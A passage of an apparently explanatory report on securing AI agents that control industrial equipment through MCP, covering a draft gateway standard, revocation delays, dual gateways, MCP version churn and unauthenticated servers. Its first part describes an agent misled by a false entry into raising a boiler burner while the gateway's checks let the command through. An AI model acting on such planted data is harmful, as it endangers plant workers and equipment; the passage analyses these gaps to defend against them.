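The safe range is the only check here that might stop this command, but it appears only in the example. The draft does not require gateways to have it, so a manufacturer could leave it out and still comply.

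A range would not catch every harmful decision either. If the false entry leads the agent to leave the burner at 850 degrees, the gateway has no command to check while the pressure continues to rise. The agent's message includes the pressure reading and its reason for the change, but the gateway's listed checks do not compare these with the sensor. A gateway that read the sensor itself could refuse to raise the burner while the pressure was high, but it would need rules about boilers as well as rules about keys.

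Once someone realises that the agent has been misled, the plant can revoke its passport, and every gateway should block it within a second. The delay before anyone notices matters far more. If the agent may make *r* writes a minute and the plant takes *t* minutes to notice, the agent can make up to

*N* = *r* × *t*

writes before the revocation. The draft's sample passport allows ten a minute, so five minutes gives the agent 50 writes, and one may be enough to cause damage.

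For more dangerous equipment, the draft requires two gateways to verify each command. This protects against a faulty or compromised gateway, but both gateways would accept the misled agent's valid signature. The draft also calls for a second authorisation for the most safety-critical commands. That could stop the agent if the authorisation came from a person, or from a program that had not read the same false entry.

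### Five versions in 21 months

MCP changes much faster than industrial protocols. Its first version with OAuth came less than five months after the original release, while the version of Modbus with TLS came 39 years after the original. From November 2024 to July 2026, a new version of MCP appeared about every five months on average. At that rate, MCP would go through about 46 versions in 20 years, and industrial controllers often stay in service at least that long.

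Most MCP servers were at least two versions behind in scans by Censys and Wiz. In April 2026, Censys found 89 percent of servers using the March 2025 version and fewer than 2 percent using either of the two later ones. Wiz reports that nearly all the servers it found still used the 2024 version. The results may differ because the client and server agree on a version when they connect, and the outcome can depend on which version the scanner proposes. Samuel Colvin, who helps maintain MCP's Python software, acknowledged to Olvera in 2025 that many servers were late in adding authentication, but said the work was "moving unbelievably fast compared to most protocols".

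A developer can add OAuth to an MCP server in an update, which avoids the cost of replacing equipment, one of the main obstacles in industry. Many servers also don't last long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 42 percent had disappeared three days later. But their replacements may be just as open. Many operators of OPC UA servers left the built-in authentication off because certificates took work to set up. Similarly, an MCP developer who wants OAuth has to connect a login service and test it with different clients, while a server without authentication works immediately.

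Changing the default settings in MCP development kits could therefore do more to increase authentication than another version of the specification. Developers build most MCP software from shared kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of them a month. If those kits refused anonymous requests unless a developer chose otherwise, that one change would affect many servers. The water companies' shared profile had a similarly broad effect on DNP3.

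Frequent protocol revisions can be a burden for a plant. The July 2026 version of MCP broke compatibility with earlier ones, and its maintainers allowed ten weeks for testing before the final release. They promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature and do not expect to break compatibility regularly (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even so, a plant that can test new software only during an annual shutdown might have just one chance to adapt. It makes sense to keep MCP in an adapter or gateway that engineers can update without touching the controller. The connection from there to an old Modbus controller will remain unauthenticated until the plant replaces the controller or puts a security device directly in front of it.
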